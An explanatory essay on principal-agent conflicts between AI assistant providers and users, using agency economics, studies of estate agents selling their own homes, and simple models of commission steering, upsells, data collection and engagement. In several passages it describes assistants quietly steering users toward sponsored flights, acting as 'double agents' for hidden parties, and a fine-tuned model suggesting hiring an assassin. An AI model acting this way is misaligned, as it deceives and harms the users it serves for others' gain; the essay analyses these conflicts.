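# Principal-agent conflicts between AI assistant providers and their users

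## What is a principal-agent conflict, and who is whose agent when someone uses an AI assistant?

A principal-agent conflict arises when one party acts on behalf of another but stands to gain by acting against the other's interest. Economists developed the idea for relationships such as those between managers and shareholders, tenants and landlords, and doctors and patients. It applies equally to the companies that offer AI assistants such as ChatGPT and the people who use them.

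Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on a booking site for a flight to Chicago next Friday. Two flights suit her, with similar departure times, at $300 and $560. The airline selling the more expensive ticket pays the booking company a 10 percent commission, and the other airline pays nothing. If the assistant recommends the $560 flight and she buys it, the company earns $56 and she spends $260 more than she had to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on the same arrangement, in which a company earns extra commission on certain airlines' flights and asks its model to prioritize those flights. They list the assistants of Expedia, Booking.com and Amazon among the systems that already have to both satisfy customers and bring in profit.

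### Principal, agent and agency cost

The traveller is the principal, the person being acted for, and the booking company is the agent, which acts for her through its assistant. Stephen Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), used "agent" for anyone who acts for or represents another in some range of decisions. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, also required the principal to delegate some authority to decide. An assistant that books the ticket clearly has such authority. One that only recommends flights leaves the purchase to the traveller, but she has still delegated the search, which can determine what she buys because she can't choose the $300 flight if she never hears of it.

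The term "agent" is broader in economics than in law. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, even counted a driver who causes a collision as the agent of the person whose car he damages, because the driver's care affects the victim and the victim cannot easily observe it. So the booking company can be the traveller's agent in the economic sense even if the law does not oblige it to look after her.

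The company knows fares the traveller has not seen, and it knows what instructions it gave the assistant. Arrow distinguishes two problems, hidden action and hidden information. Under hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, as a patient cannot check whether a physician has been as diligent as possible. Under hidden information, the principal may see what the agent does but lacks the facts needed to judge it. The traveller faces both problems, because she does not see the instruction to favour the paying airline and has no list of fares against which to check the recommendation. She also cannot work backwards from the result, because it depends partly on chance. A $560 fare might mean that the assistant steered her towards an option because it pays the company, or just that flights are expensive that Friday.

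She loses money only because the company's interest differs from hers and she cannot see what it is doing. If both airlines paid the same flat fee per ticket, the company would still know more than she does but would have no reason to use that knowledge against her. (A percentage fee would still favour the more expensive airline.) If the commission stayed in place but she could see it and both fares, she would book the $300 flight. Laffont and Martimort (2001) make the general argument in *The Theory of Incentives I*. When an agent has different aims but no private information, the principal can offer a contract that controls its conduct perfectly. People who share the same aims but hold different information still have to coordinate as a team, but none of them needs to be restrained.

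*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) disputes half of this. It calls competing incentives "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem, because an agent that shares the principal's aims can still fail her by accident when one of them knows more than the other. That is true, but such a failure is a mistake that better incentives would not fix. A more serious reservation is that Laffont and Martimort assume the principal proposes the contract and a court enforces it, whereas the user of an AI assistant typically proposes nothing and either accepts the company's terms or goes elsewhere. Full information therefore protects her only if she can act on it, by buying the other ticket or switching to another assistant.

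The resulting loss is an agency cost. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing its own good conduct (bonding), and the loss that remains despite both (residual loss). If the traveller simply trusts the assistant, the residual loss is her $260. If she spends half an hour on a comparison site and finds the cheaper flight, she loses nothing on the ticket, but the half-hour is still an agency cost, and it removes much of the reason for using an assistant. Bonding might be an outside audit that the company pays for. The traveller's $260 loss is far larger than the company's $56 gain, so a conflict can be expensive for the principal even when the agent gains little from it.

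### Who controls the answer

The traveller deals with one assistant, but several parties have shaped what it tells her. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe how a model's behaviour develops in stages. The company that develops the model first trains it to predict the next word in a sequence, then adjusts it so that its outputs earn higher scores from human raters or better fit a set of written principles. Filters can modify the result further, as can a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives with the user's request and that the user generally does not see. The company that deploys the model writes the system prompt and chooses which flights the assistant can search, what the service costs and what happens to the conversation afterwards. Sponsors, such as the airline paying the commission, pay the deploying company and need not work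 on the model themselves.

One company may fill several of these roles. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish firms that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from firms that adapt other companies' models to particular uses, such as Harvey and Sierra. The provider is the company that offers the assistant to the user and decides its instructions, prices and use of data, whether or not it trained the model. A provider that uses another company's model depends on that company, much as the user depends on the provider.

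Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for parties, such as model providers and advertisers, whose interests an assistant may serve without the user's knowledge. They take up Whitt and Schneier's worry about "double agents", assistants that quietly put someone else's interests first while the user believes that she alone gives the orders. Stocker and Lehr grant that search engines and social media raised the same problem earlier, but they see a new element in how closely people work with an assistant. They note the paradox that the better an assistant serves its user, the more she trusts and depends on it, and the more vulnerable she becomes if it acts against her interests.

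The term "shadow principals" implies that the software is an agent with several principals. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) also treats the software as the agent. For conflicts over money, it is simpler to treat the provider as the agent and the assistant as its instrument. The company receives the commission and may change its conduct if its income is threatened, whereas Kolt doubts that financial rewards and penalties would have much effect on software. A computer program also cannot at present be an agent under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the most authoritative summary of the American common law on the subject.

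Jensen and Meckling warned against thinking of firms as if they had motives and intentions, because a firm's conduct results from bargains among many people with conflicting aims. "What the provider wants" is therefore shorthand for what its financial incentives favour, and doesn't imply that anyone at the booking company wished the traveller harm.

### Errors, misaligned models and conflicted providers

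An assistant can give a bad answer without any conflict of interest. Wu and colleagues mention Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a refund policy that did not exist and that the airline eventually had to honour. The airline gained nothing from the error. Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons why software fails to act on what people want: people cannot spell out all their preferences, and the software misreads or invents things. If a traveller forgets to say that she cannot fly before noon, even the most faithful assistant may book her a morning flight.

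A misaligned model has acquired a tendency in training that its provider did not intend. Hadfield and Koh stress that designers cannot be sure what their models are optimising. Their example is a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code, which then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) defines a less extreme possibility, "adversarial delegation", in which the assistant recommends more expensive products, on average, to wealthy users than to poor ones, though the users never asked it to take their means into account. The definition compares only the information the assistant receives with the prices of the products it recommends, so it does not require the software to intend anything.

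The booking company's assistant, on the other hand, works as designed. Its provider has a conflict of interest, and the model does what the provider wants at the user's expense. Only this case is a principal-agent conflict between provider and user.

The traveller can't tell whether the $560 recommendation comes from a misread fare table, a habit acquired in training of showing well-off people more expensive flights, or a system prompt that favours airlines that pay the booking company. One test is how much a correction would cost the provider. The booking company has good reason to fix a faulty fare table, but rewriting the system prompt would cost it $56 a ticket.

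However, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that misalignment can become a matter of loyalty. Its example is a company that trains its model on a flawed measure of what is good for users, knows of the flaw, and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement (how often and how long people use the assistant). This seems right, since the company is choosing to keep the flaw. But whether a flaw is a matter of loyalty then depends on what the company knew, which outsiders can rarely establish.

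The same paper draws on the law of fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and trustees who must put a client's interest first. It treats a conflict of interest as a breach of loyalty even if no harm results. Economists treat the conflict and the resulting loss separately, so if the booking company ignores its commission and recommends the $300 flight, the conflict still exists but the residual loss is zero.

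### How providers earn money

A provider's interests can conflict with the user's in different ways, depending on how the provider makes money. Shahidi and colleagues list several possibilities: a subscription, a fee per prompt or per token (a short piece of text, the unit companies use to measure a model's work), a limited free version alongside a premium plan, advertising, or a bundle with a phone or a delivery service. The provider may also earn commissions on sales, as the booking company does. In *AI Loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) observed that companies can also use assistants to harvest data for developing products, targeting advertising and training further systems.

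Advertising has recently become more important. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. It had added eleven countries by December. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and the pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

These sources of income create three conflicts, over selling, data and engagement. A provider may earn money when the user buys an upgrade she does not need or chooses a sponsored option, meaning one whose seller pays the provider. Money that depends on which answer the user gets is called side revenue. The provider may also gain from learning more about her than her request requires, or when a conversation continues after she has what she came for. Advertising can create all three conflicts at once,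 because it earns more when users stay longer and when advertisers know more about them. A subscription reduces some of the pressure, because a dissatisfied subscriber can cancel, but a provider with free and paid plans still profits from persuading people to take the paid one. A source of income gives a provider a motive but does not show that the provider acts on it.

### How the idea reached AI assistants

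In 2020, when the familiar AI assistants were Siri, Alexa and their contemporaries, Aguirre and colleagues compared AI systems with doctors and lawyers. People assume that a doctor or a lawyer acts in their interest, but no rule required the same of an AI system. They called the missing quality AI loyalty, and defined a system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts the user's interests first. They described three such conflicts. An assistant might push purchases from one vendor without disclosing it, gather personal information whether or not this benefits the user, or serve a business that captures people's time in order to sell advertisements. They presumed that the software has no interests of its own, and so traced these conflicts to the companies that make it.

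Another line of work, on the alignment problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, treated the designer as the principal and the machine as the agent. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), compared the goals that designers write for AI systems to contracts, which can never cover every contingency. This theory concerns models that don't do what their designers intended, and it has little bearing on a provider that gets exactly the behaviour it asked for.

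Two chapters for a 2025 handbook from the US National Bureau of Economic Research examine the question using the economics of markets. Hadfield and Koh point out that assistants which buy on people's behalf could be systematically biased towards certain marketplaces or open to manipulation by third parties, and that prices would then stop reflecting what people want. Shahidi and colleagues compare an assistant that the user brings with one that a platform lends her. The platform's assistant is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer her towards what suits the platform.

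Kolt, in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, combined the economic theory with the common law of agency and examined information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation. The discussion of loyalty cites the 2020 paper and reaches a similar conclusion. There is limited but growing evidence that AI systems pursue interests of their own. But for-profit corporations build the most advanced systems, and Kolt finds that these systems do not by default show users the undivided loyalty that the law expects of human agents.

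All of these works argue mainly from theory and analogy. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question, and researchers have only begun to measure it for AI assistants. Economists have had much longer to study what agents cost their clients in house sales, a market that Jensen and Meckling named as an example of the problem in 1976.

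## What does the case of the real-estate agent show?

An estate agent who sells a client's house usually earns a percentage of the price, so he gains from a higher price, but only a little. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) puts the usual American commission at 6 percent. The seller's agent and the buyer's agent split it evenly, and each passes about half of his 3 percent to his firm. The seller's agent therefore keeps about 1.5 percent of the price, or $15 of every extra $1,000. He also takes on much of the expense and work of selling, because he pays for advertisements, shows buyers around, holds open houses and negotiates.

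### Why the agent prefers a quick sale

Suppose an owner has an offer of $300,000, and her agent knows that two more weeks on the market would bring $310,000. She would keep 94 percent of the extra $10,000, which is $9,400. If two weeks of interest and upkeep cost her $1,000, waiting leaves her $8,400 better off. The agent would keep $150. If two weeks of his time and advertising cost $250, waiting leaves him $100 worse off. She should wait, but he does better if she sells now, and so he advises her to sell. (The two waiting costs are illustrative.)

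More generally, if the agent keeps a share *s* of any price increase and waiting costs him *c*, he gains from waiting only when the increase exceeds *c*/*s*. Here *c*/*s* is $250/0.015, or about $16,667. The owner gains from any increase above $1,000/0.94, or about $1,064. Their interests conflict when the increase falls between those two figures. Levitt and Syverson do a similar calculation in which each week of waiting costs the agent $200, and find that he would need an offer $13,333 higher to gain from waiting another week. They contrast this with sharecropping, in which the farmer typically keeps half the crop and some economists still find serious distortions.

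The owner may know all this and still follow his advice. Often selling is best for both of them, because no better offer is likely. But she can't tell that case from one in which waiting two weeks would bring another $10,000, because he recommends accepting in both. Levitt and Syverson, building on a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, conclude that if the agent knows enough more than the owner, the best she can do is take the biased advice. Telling her that an offer is exceptionally good wouldn't help, because he would have reason to say so about any offer he wanted her to accept. He could make the claim credible by offering to pay her something if she accepted.

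### What agents do with their own houses

An owner who accepts $300,000 never learns that she could have had $310,000, and she cannot observe whether the agent would follow his own advice. Levitt and Syverson therefore looked at how agents sell their own houses. An agent selling his own house knows the market just as well, but he receives the gain from waiting and bears the cost. If agents take longer to sell their own houses than comparable houses belonging to clients, and get higher prices, they are probably advising clients to sell sooner than they would themselves. The comparison can reveal, on average, a hidden action that no client could detect in her own sale. Few experts can be studied this way. Surgeons don't operate on themselves, and the provider of an AI assistant has no obvious equivalent of a house to sell.

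The data came from the service Chicago-area agents use to share listings with one another. It records whether the agent has a stake in the house. Levitt and Syverson left out homes that sold twice within three years, in case someone had renovated them for resale. That left 98,038 sales of single-family homes in 34 suburbs between 1992 and 2002, including 3,330 sales of agents' own homes.

On average, agents' homes sold for $48,445 more than other homes on the same block, but they were also larger and newer, and more of them had features such as fireplaces and master bathrooms. Levitt and Syverson controlled for such differences step by step. With controls for the town, the year and the size of the house, agents' homes sold for 4.8 percent more and took 17 days longer to sell. Adding age, style, building material and amenities reduced the gaps to 4.2 percent and 11 days, and adding words from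 the written description, such as "granite" and "as-is", reduced them to 3.8 percent and 10 days. Finally, they compared only houses on the same block, which have much the same schools, crime and transport. Agents' homes still took 9.5 days longer to sell and sold for 3.7 percent more, or about $7,700 on the median house, which sold for $208,000. The version of the study published in a journal in 2008 has the same main figures.

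If the premium comes from what agents know and owners don't, it should be smaller where owners can find out more for themselves. An owner on a street of near-identical houses can judge the value of hers from what her neighbours' houses sold for. Owners also learned more as listings and sale prices went online during the 1990s. Levitt and Syverson therefore divided the sales by how similar the houses on a street were and by when each sale took place.

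| Sales compared | Price premium on agents' own homes | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with the most varied houses | 4.3% | 9.5 |
| Blocks with moderately varied houses | 3.9% | 11.9 |
| Blocks with the most similar houses | 2.3% | 5.1 |
| 1992–1995 | 4.9% | 15.2 |
| 1996–1999 | 3.2% | 8.0 |
| 2000–2002 | 2.9% | 2.5 |

The price premiums fit the prediction. The estimates of extra days on the market are much less precise, and the differences of 5.1 and 2.5 days could easily be due to chance. The market also sped up as the internet spread. Levitt and Syverson estimate that comparable houses sold 34 to 45 days faster in 1999–2002 than in 1993. In a faster market, the next offer comes sooner and the agent loses less by waiting, so his advice might have improved even if owners had learned nothing from the internet.

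Levitt and Syverson also looked at buyers who had no agent. The seller's agent then keeps both halves of the commission, so he has twice as much to lose if the deal falls through. The premium on agents' own homes was 5.2 percent when the buyer had no agent and 3.3 percent when the buyer had one. But clients got no more from buyers without agents than from other buyers. Levitt and Syverson interpret this to mean that agents bargain hard with uninformed buyers when selling their own homes but won't risk a double commission to do the same for a client.

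### Better houses or more patient sellers?

The 3.7 percent premium on agents' own homes measures biased advice only if those homes and clients' homes are otherwise alike. Agents may have better taste or look after their houses better, and listings may not record these differences. As Levitt and Syverson added controls, the premium fell only slightly. To estimate how much unrecorded differences could matter, they extended that trend to the price differences they could not explain, which gave a premium of 3.4 percent and a delay of 5.7 days. When they controlled for which agent handled the sale, the premium was 2.9 percent and the delay 6.5 days.

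Levitt and Syverson also argue that a more attractive house should sell sooner, but agents' own homes sold later. The same reasoning counts against the usual explanation that agents put less effort into selling their clients' houses. If agents simply worked harder on their own houses, those houses should sell for more and at least as quickly. They therefore blame biased advice rather than lack of effort.

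The argument is weaker than it looks, because better houses don't always sell faster. In Levitt and Syverson's estimates, homes with "granite" in the listing sold for about 9 percent more and took 12 days longer, and agents used the word more often for their own homes than for clients'. (Homes with "stunning" in the listing did sell about eight days sooner.)

Patience is a less likely explanation. A seller who willingly gave up 3.7 percent to sell 9.5 days earlier would be discounting the future at 140 percent a year. Even a high discount rate of 20 percent would explain only half a percentage point of the premium. Levitt and Syverson also see no reason to expect agents to tolerate more risk than other sellers, since a fall in house prices reduces both their earnings and the value of their homes.

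But some clients are in a hurry to sell. Xie (2018), in *Who Is "Misleading" Whom in Real Estate Transactions?*, found that in Indiana mainly institutions' homes sold for less and faster than agents' own. The institutions were keen to sell, so part of the gap reflected what the client wanted. The gap also came mainly from agents with little or moderate experience, which would be surprising if the most knowledgeable agents exploited their clients most. Forced sales do not seem to explain the Chicago result, because the premium was still 3.6 percent after Levitt and Syverson dropped 15,232 homes whose listings suggested a problem property, although that would not have removed every institutional seller.

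Rutherford, Springer and Yavas (2005) found a similar premium in *Conflicts between principals and agents*. Agents' own houses sold for about 4.5 percent more than clients' houses, but no faster. This again suggests that something other than extra effort explains the premium, but it doesn't show whether the agents' houses were better.

The most serious challenge comes from *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018), which makes much fuller use of the written descriptions. It covers sales in Phoenix from 2000 to 2013 and in Atlanta from 2007 to 2016. From the 2,000 most common words in each city's listings, a statistical procedure picked out about 600 that helped predict either the price of a house or whether an agent owned it. Levitt and Syverson had used a list of 61 words and phrases.

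Without the descriptions, Liu and colleagues found premiums of 4.1 percent in Phoenix and 3.3 percent in Atlanta, close to the earlier results. With them, the premium fell to 1.7 percent in Phoenix and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in Atlanta. The words most typical of agents' own homes described modest improvements, such as new paint and new appliances. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions at random among the houses, the premium returned almost to its original size, so the fall was not just a result of adding hundreds of variables. They conclude that most of the premium that earlier studies attributed to biased advice came from better-presented houses.

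This is a strong objection, but it does not show that the bias is zero. Some premium remains in Phoenix. In Atlanta, with finer controls for location, the estimate was also 1.7 percent, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the original 3.3 percent. The conflict can also affect whether a house is repainted. An agent might repaint his own house before selling it but not suggest this to a client, because it would delay the sale. That is biased advice, and a study that compares repainted houses only with other repainted houses will not detect it.

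Liu and colleagues also found that, before they took account of the descriptions, the premium rose over time in both cities, although property websites were giving owners more information. This makes Levitt and Syverson's explanation harder to accept, because they had attributed a fall in the premium around Chicago to the internet. The cost of biased advice is therefore probably less than 3.7 percent of the price, but nobody has established how much less.

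Evidence that agents respond to commissions comes from their work for buyers as well as from sales of their own homes. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, examined 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts, where sellers offered different commissions to the agents who brought buyers. Homes with lower commissions were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer to sell. Barwick and colleagues attribute this to buyers' agents steering their clients elsewhere, rather than to less eager sellers or less effort by the sellers' agents. A booking company that recommends the airline paying it a commission has much the same conflict.

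### Selling without an agent

Even a biased agent may know enough to leave the owner better off than if she sold the house herself. Comparing sales of clients' homes with sales of agents' own homes cannot show whether this is true, because it compares experts who have a conflict of interest with experts who don't, rather than with owners who sell without an agent.

*The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms* (Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné, 2009) compares homes that owners sold through a website, FSBOMadison.com, with homes on the agents' listing service. Owners who used the website got prices that were no lower, before commission, than those the agents' clients got. But the website homes took longer to sell and were less likely to sell, so the agents' clients got a faster and more certain sale for their commission rather than a higher price.

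Those clients got both the agent's advice and a place on the agents' listing service. *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?* (Bernheim and Meer, 2008) separates the two by studying home sales on Stanford University's campus, where nearly every seller uses the same free listing service, with or without a broker. Only faculty and some senior staff may own the roughly 800 homes there. Between 1980 and 2008, brokers' clients got 43 percent more on average than owners who sold alone, but this was because brokers handled the more valuable homes. When Bernheim and Meer compared successive sales of the same home, using a broker lowered the price by 5.9 percent. The estimate rose to as much as 7.7 percent when they allowed prices to follow different trends for different kinds of home. Together, the lower price and the commission cost the seller nearly $100,000 on the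 average home.

These estimates rest on few brokered sales, only 133 of the 755 sales in the main sample. The 5.9 percent estimate is not statistically significant at the usual level, though the larger ones are. Stanford is also an unusual market, with well-educated sellers and a small pool of eligible buyers, so a broker may have less to offer there than elsewhere. Bernheim and Meer reply that buyers' brokers do most of the work of finding buyers, and that an owner anywhere can pay for an appraisal to learn what her house is worth.

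Bernheim and Meer suspect that professors who paid a broker and got a lower price did not know what the broker was costing them. After an early version of the study circulated on campus in late 2006, the share of sellers using a broker fell from 59.5 percent in 2006 to 28.6 percent in 2007.

### Biased advice without lies

A better contract is hard to write. The owner could offer a commission that rises steeply above a certain price, but to choose that price she needs the knowledge she is hiring the agent for. A firm could buy the house and resell it, as dealers do with used cars, and keep the whole gain from waiting for a higher offer. But Levitt and Syverson estimate the interest on a $200,000 house at $1,000 to $1,500 a month, which over several months could exceed the loss from biased advice. They find it puzzling that more owners don't hire an appraiser, who charges little and has no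 stake in the sale.

Giving the agent a somewhat larger stake helps only a little. If the agent in the example kept the full 3 percent, he would gain $300 from the extra $10,000 and would advise the owner to wait. But he would still prefer a quick sale whenever waiting would add less than $8,333 to the price, even though the owner gains from waiting if it adds more than $1,064. Agents at the RE/MAX chain keep their full commission and pay the chain a fixed fee. Levitt and Syverson cite a study by Henry Munneke and Abdullah Yavas that found no difference between these agents and others in prices or selling times, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

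The size of the agent's stake matters only in relation to his own costs. If waiting cost him about $16, his share of the costs would match his 1.5 percent share of the gains, and he would want to wait exactly when the owner does. Because waiting costs him $250, he wants to sell too soon. If it cost him nothing, he would hold out for increases too small to cover the owner's expenses.

The agent can do all this without lying. He can tell the owner that $300,000 is a fair offer, that the next one might be lower and that nobody can promise her more. He need only leave out that he expects $310,000 in two weeks and that he would wait if the house were his. Any expert who gains little from a better result and must do the extra work himself can give biased advice in the same way.

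## How does the estate agent model carry over to an AI assistant?

An estate agent recommends a quick sale when the work he saves is worth more to him than his share of a higher price. The provider of an AI assistant makes a similar comparison, because it may earn money from a bad answer and bears only part of the user's loss. A simplified model with invented numbers shows how the provider's gain compares with its share of the loss when it sells something, collects data or prolongs a conversation.

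### The provider's payoff

Suppose the provider's payoff from an answer is

payoff = λ × (user's benefit) + side revenue

λ is the provider's stake, the share of the user's gain or loss that reaches the provider. If answers that cost users $100 on average lead to $10 in lost renewals, λ is 0.1. Side revenue is net of any extra cost of supplying the answer.

Let A be the better answer for the user and B the worse one. The provider prefers B when

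extra side revenue from B > λ × (what the user loses by getting B)

The house sale fits this condition. With a stake of 0.015, the agent gives up $150 in commission by advising the owner to sell now, but saves himself $250 in work. A contract fixes the agent's stake, whereas λ depends on whether users ever learn that an answer was bad and on what they then do.

Health economists have long used a similar formula. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, modelled a physician who weighs a patient's benefit from treatment against the hospital's profit. They called a physician who weighs the two equally, dollar for dollar, a "perfect agent". They thought most physicians give the patient's benefit less weight than this, because hospitals have more power over physicians than patients do.

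An agent may put weight λ on the customer's interests for several reasons. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models an adviser who receives commissions from two competing sellers but also wants the customer to buy the more suitable product. The adviser may fear a fine or the loss of future business, or may care about the customer. For a company, λ mostly reflects the risk of fines and lost business, although staff who care about users could raise it.

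### Recommending the dearer flight

Suppose two equally good flights cost $200 and $380, and only the airline selling the more expensive one pays a commission, of 10 percent. Recommending the $380 flight earns the provider $38 and costs the user an extra $180. The provider does better by recommending it if 38 > 180λ, that is, if λ is below about 0.21.

The result depends heavily on the difference in price. If the cheaper flight cost $360, the provider would still earn $38 but the user would lose only $20, so steering her would be profitable even if the provider bore her whole loss. A provider therefore has most reason to steer when steering harms each user only a little, which is also when users are least likely to notice.

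If both airlines paid 10 percent, the provider would earn an extra $18 from the more expensive flight and would have an incentive to steer users towards it whenever λ was below 0.1, which is also the commission rate. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes this incentive at shopping websites, which profit more from expensive versions of a product because they charge sellers a share of the price. A user who suspects the bias can set a maximum price in her request, but the site may try to infer what she originally wanted instead of taking the limit literally.

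A sponsor can also offset a provider's larger stake by paying it more. If λ were 0.3, the provider would need more than $54 to recommend the $380 flight, and the airline could pay that by raising its commission from 10 percent to 15 percent. But rival sellers can also raise their commissions. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, commissions bias the advice only when one is larger than the other, and two sellers with equal costs end up paying equal commissions, so the adviser recommends whichever product seems more suitable.

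The flights in the example are equally good, but usually the better option is uncertain. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the adviser recommends product A when the probability that it suits the customer better is at least

1/2 − (commission on A − commission on B) / 2*w*

where *w* is what the adviser loses when the customer buys the less suitable product. If A pays $38 more and *w* is $100, the threshold is 31 percent. The adviser would recommend A even when it was 65 percent sure that B was the better choice. If *w* were $38 or less, it would always recommend A. With a larger *w*, the sponsor wins only the closer calls, in which an outsider would struggle to say that the recommendation was wrong.

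### Selling an upgrade

Now suppose the provider can sell the user a $20 upgrade that is worth only $5 to her. If the upgrade costs nothing to supply, the provider gains $20 and she loses $15. The provider benefits from selling it when 20 > 15λ, or λ is below about 1.33, so even a provider that bore her whole loss would want to sell it. The incentive is stronger than in the flight example because the provider keeps the whole price of the upgrade, whereas most of the ticket price goes to the airline.

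But upgrades cost the provider money, whether they consist of a more capable model, more computation per answer or a larger usage allowance (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026, *Monetizing Intelligence*). If the upgrade costs $12 to supply, side revenue falls to $8 and selling it is worthwhile for the provider only if λ is below 0.53. At a cost of $18, λ would have to be below 0.13.

At λ = 1, the provider sells the upgrade only if supplying it costs less than the $5 it is worth to the user. That is efficient, because the upgrade creates more value than it uses up, but it is not the same as loyalty. If the upgrade costs $3 to supply, the provider gains $17 by selling it and the user still loses $15. Ellis and McGuire's perfect agent avoids this problem only because the patients in their model are fully insured and so don't pay for treatment.

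Costs can also make a provider reluctant to sell a useful upgrade. Suppose a heavy user values the $20 upgrade at $30, but serving her would cost the provider $25. She would gain $10 and the provider would lose $5, so if λ were below 0.5, the provider would rather keep her on the cheaper plan.

### Collecting data

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help her choose a restaurant, and the assistant can collect facts about her. The first four facts add 8, 6, 4 and 2 cents to the answer's value to her, and further facts add nothing. Each fact also creates a privacy risk that costs her the equivalent of 3 cents, for example because someone might steal it or use it to set the prices she sees. She would want the assistant to collect only three facts, because the fourth is worth less to her than the risk.

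The first fact is worth 9 cents to the provider in advertising and product development, the second 8 cents, and so on down to 1 cent for the ninth and nothing for the tenth. If the user can't see the privacy risk, it doesn't affect whether she stays, so the provider bears none of it. The provider therefore collects nine facts, whatever the value of λ. The six extra facts earn it 21 cents but cost the user 16 cents, because they add 18 cents of risk and improve the answer by only 2 cents' worth.

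Telling her about the risk might not help much. If she knew about it and λ were 0.5, each fact would cost the provider 1.5 cents in lost goodwill, so it would collect eight facts instead of nine. Even at λ = 1, it would collect six. She can protect herself better by holding information back. Ji and colleagues give the example of a business user who leaves out internal procedures because she fears the provider will use the conversation for advertising. But the assistant then knows less about her problem and gives her worse advice.

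### Prolonging the conversation

Engagement differs from the other examples because the provider can want too little of it as well as too much. Let the user's benefit from a conversation of *t* minutes be

12*t* − *t*²

Each extra minute helps her less than the one before, and eventually extra minutes waste her time. Her benefit increases by 12 − 2*t* per extra minute. This rate reaches zero at 6 minutes, so that is the best length for her and gives her a total benefit of 36.

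Suppose λ is 0.5 and advertising earns the provider 2 per minute after costs. Its payoff is

0.5(12*t* − *t*²) + 2*t* = 8*t* − 0.5*t*²

An extra minute adds 8 − *t* to this, so the provider prefers a conversation of 8 minutes. The user's benefit falls to 32.

Now suppose she pays a flat subscription instead. The fee is the same however long she talks, so it does not affect the preferred length, but each minute costs the provider 1 in computing. Its payoff, apart from the fee, is

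0.5(12*t* − *t*²) − *t* = 5*t* − 0.5*t*²

which is greatest at 5 minutes. The provider now wants the conversation to end too soon, and the user's benefit is 35. A subscription can therefore reverse the bias without removing it. In this example the reversed bias does less harm, but only because the cost of a minute is smaller than the advertising revenue was.

In general, if the provider earns *m* per minute after costs, its preferred length is

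*t* = 6 + *m* / 2λ

A smaller stake makes the bias worse in either direction, as the table shows.

| How the provider earns money | Net revenue per minute | Preferred length (user's benefit) if λ = 0.5 | Preferred length (user's benefit) if λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | +2 | 8 minutes (32) | 10 minutes (20) |
| Payment that exactly covers costs | 0 | 6 minutes (36) | 6 minutes (36) |
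| Subscription, with half of costs covered separately | −0.5 | 5.5 minutes (35.75) | 5 minutes (35) |
| Flat subscription | −1 | 5 minutes (35) | 4 minutes (32) |

Ellis and McGuire found the same pattern in hospitals. American hospitals used to recover the cost of whatever treatment they gave, which encouraged them to give too much. In 1983 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay a fixed amount per patient based on the diagnosis. Under fixed payment, the hospital loses money on each extra service, and the patient gets too little treatment unless the physician is a perfect agent. Ellis and McGuire proposed a smaller fixed payment plus a share of the costs. The share that leads to efficient treatment is one minus the physician's weight on the patient's benefit.

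The estate agent model's rule also works for the conversation. With λ at 0.5, someone should cover half of the provider's costs, and the provider then prefers 5.5 minutes. That is slightly shorter than the user would like, but it is efficient because any extra time would cost more to supply than it is worth to her. Under a flat subscription, half a minute of the shortfall is therefore a reasonable saving, and the other half minute comes from the conflict of interest.

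It is unclear who should pay the extra amount. Medicare could pay it for patients, but an AI user has no insurer. If she paid by the minute herself, she would want a shorter conversation. Advertising that earned 0.5 per minute would give the provider the right incentive on conversation length, but it could also bias the answers. Nobody outside the company knows λ, so nobody could choose the right amount with confidence.

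A provider could also correct the length directly by instructing the assistant to stop after 6 minutes. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* points out that the conflict would remain, because the provider would still benefit from engagement and make its next design decision with the same incentive. The paper also argues that long use can shift what people want towards things the assistant can more easily supply. The benefit formula would then change with use, and a user might come to want 8 minutes because the assistant had got her used to it.

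### The chance of being noticed

So far λ has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on how well the provider hides what it is doing. Suppose the user leaves if she notices that the assistant has steered her, and otherwise carries on as before. Steering then pays when

side revenue > (chance that she notices) × (value of the customer lost)

If the user in the flight example is worth $300 in future profit, the provider gains by steering her for the $38 commission as long as the chance that she notices is below about 13 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, the provider's expected loss is $15. This is equivalent to a λ of 0.08 on her $180 loss, well below the 0.21 needed to prevent steering. At that chance, she would have to be worth more than $760 in future profit to deter the provider.

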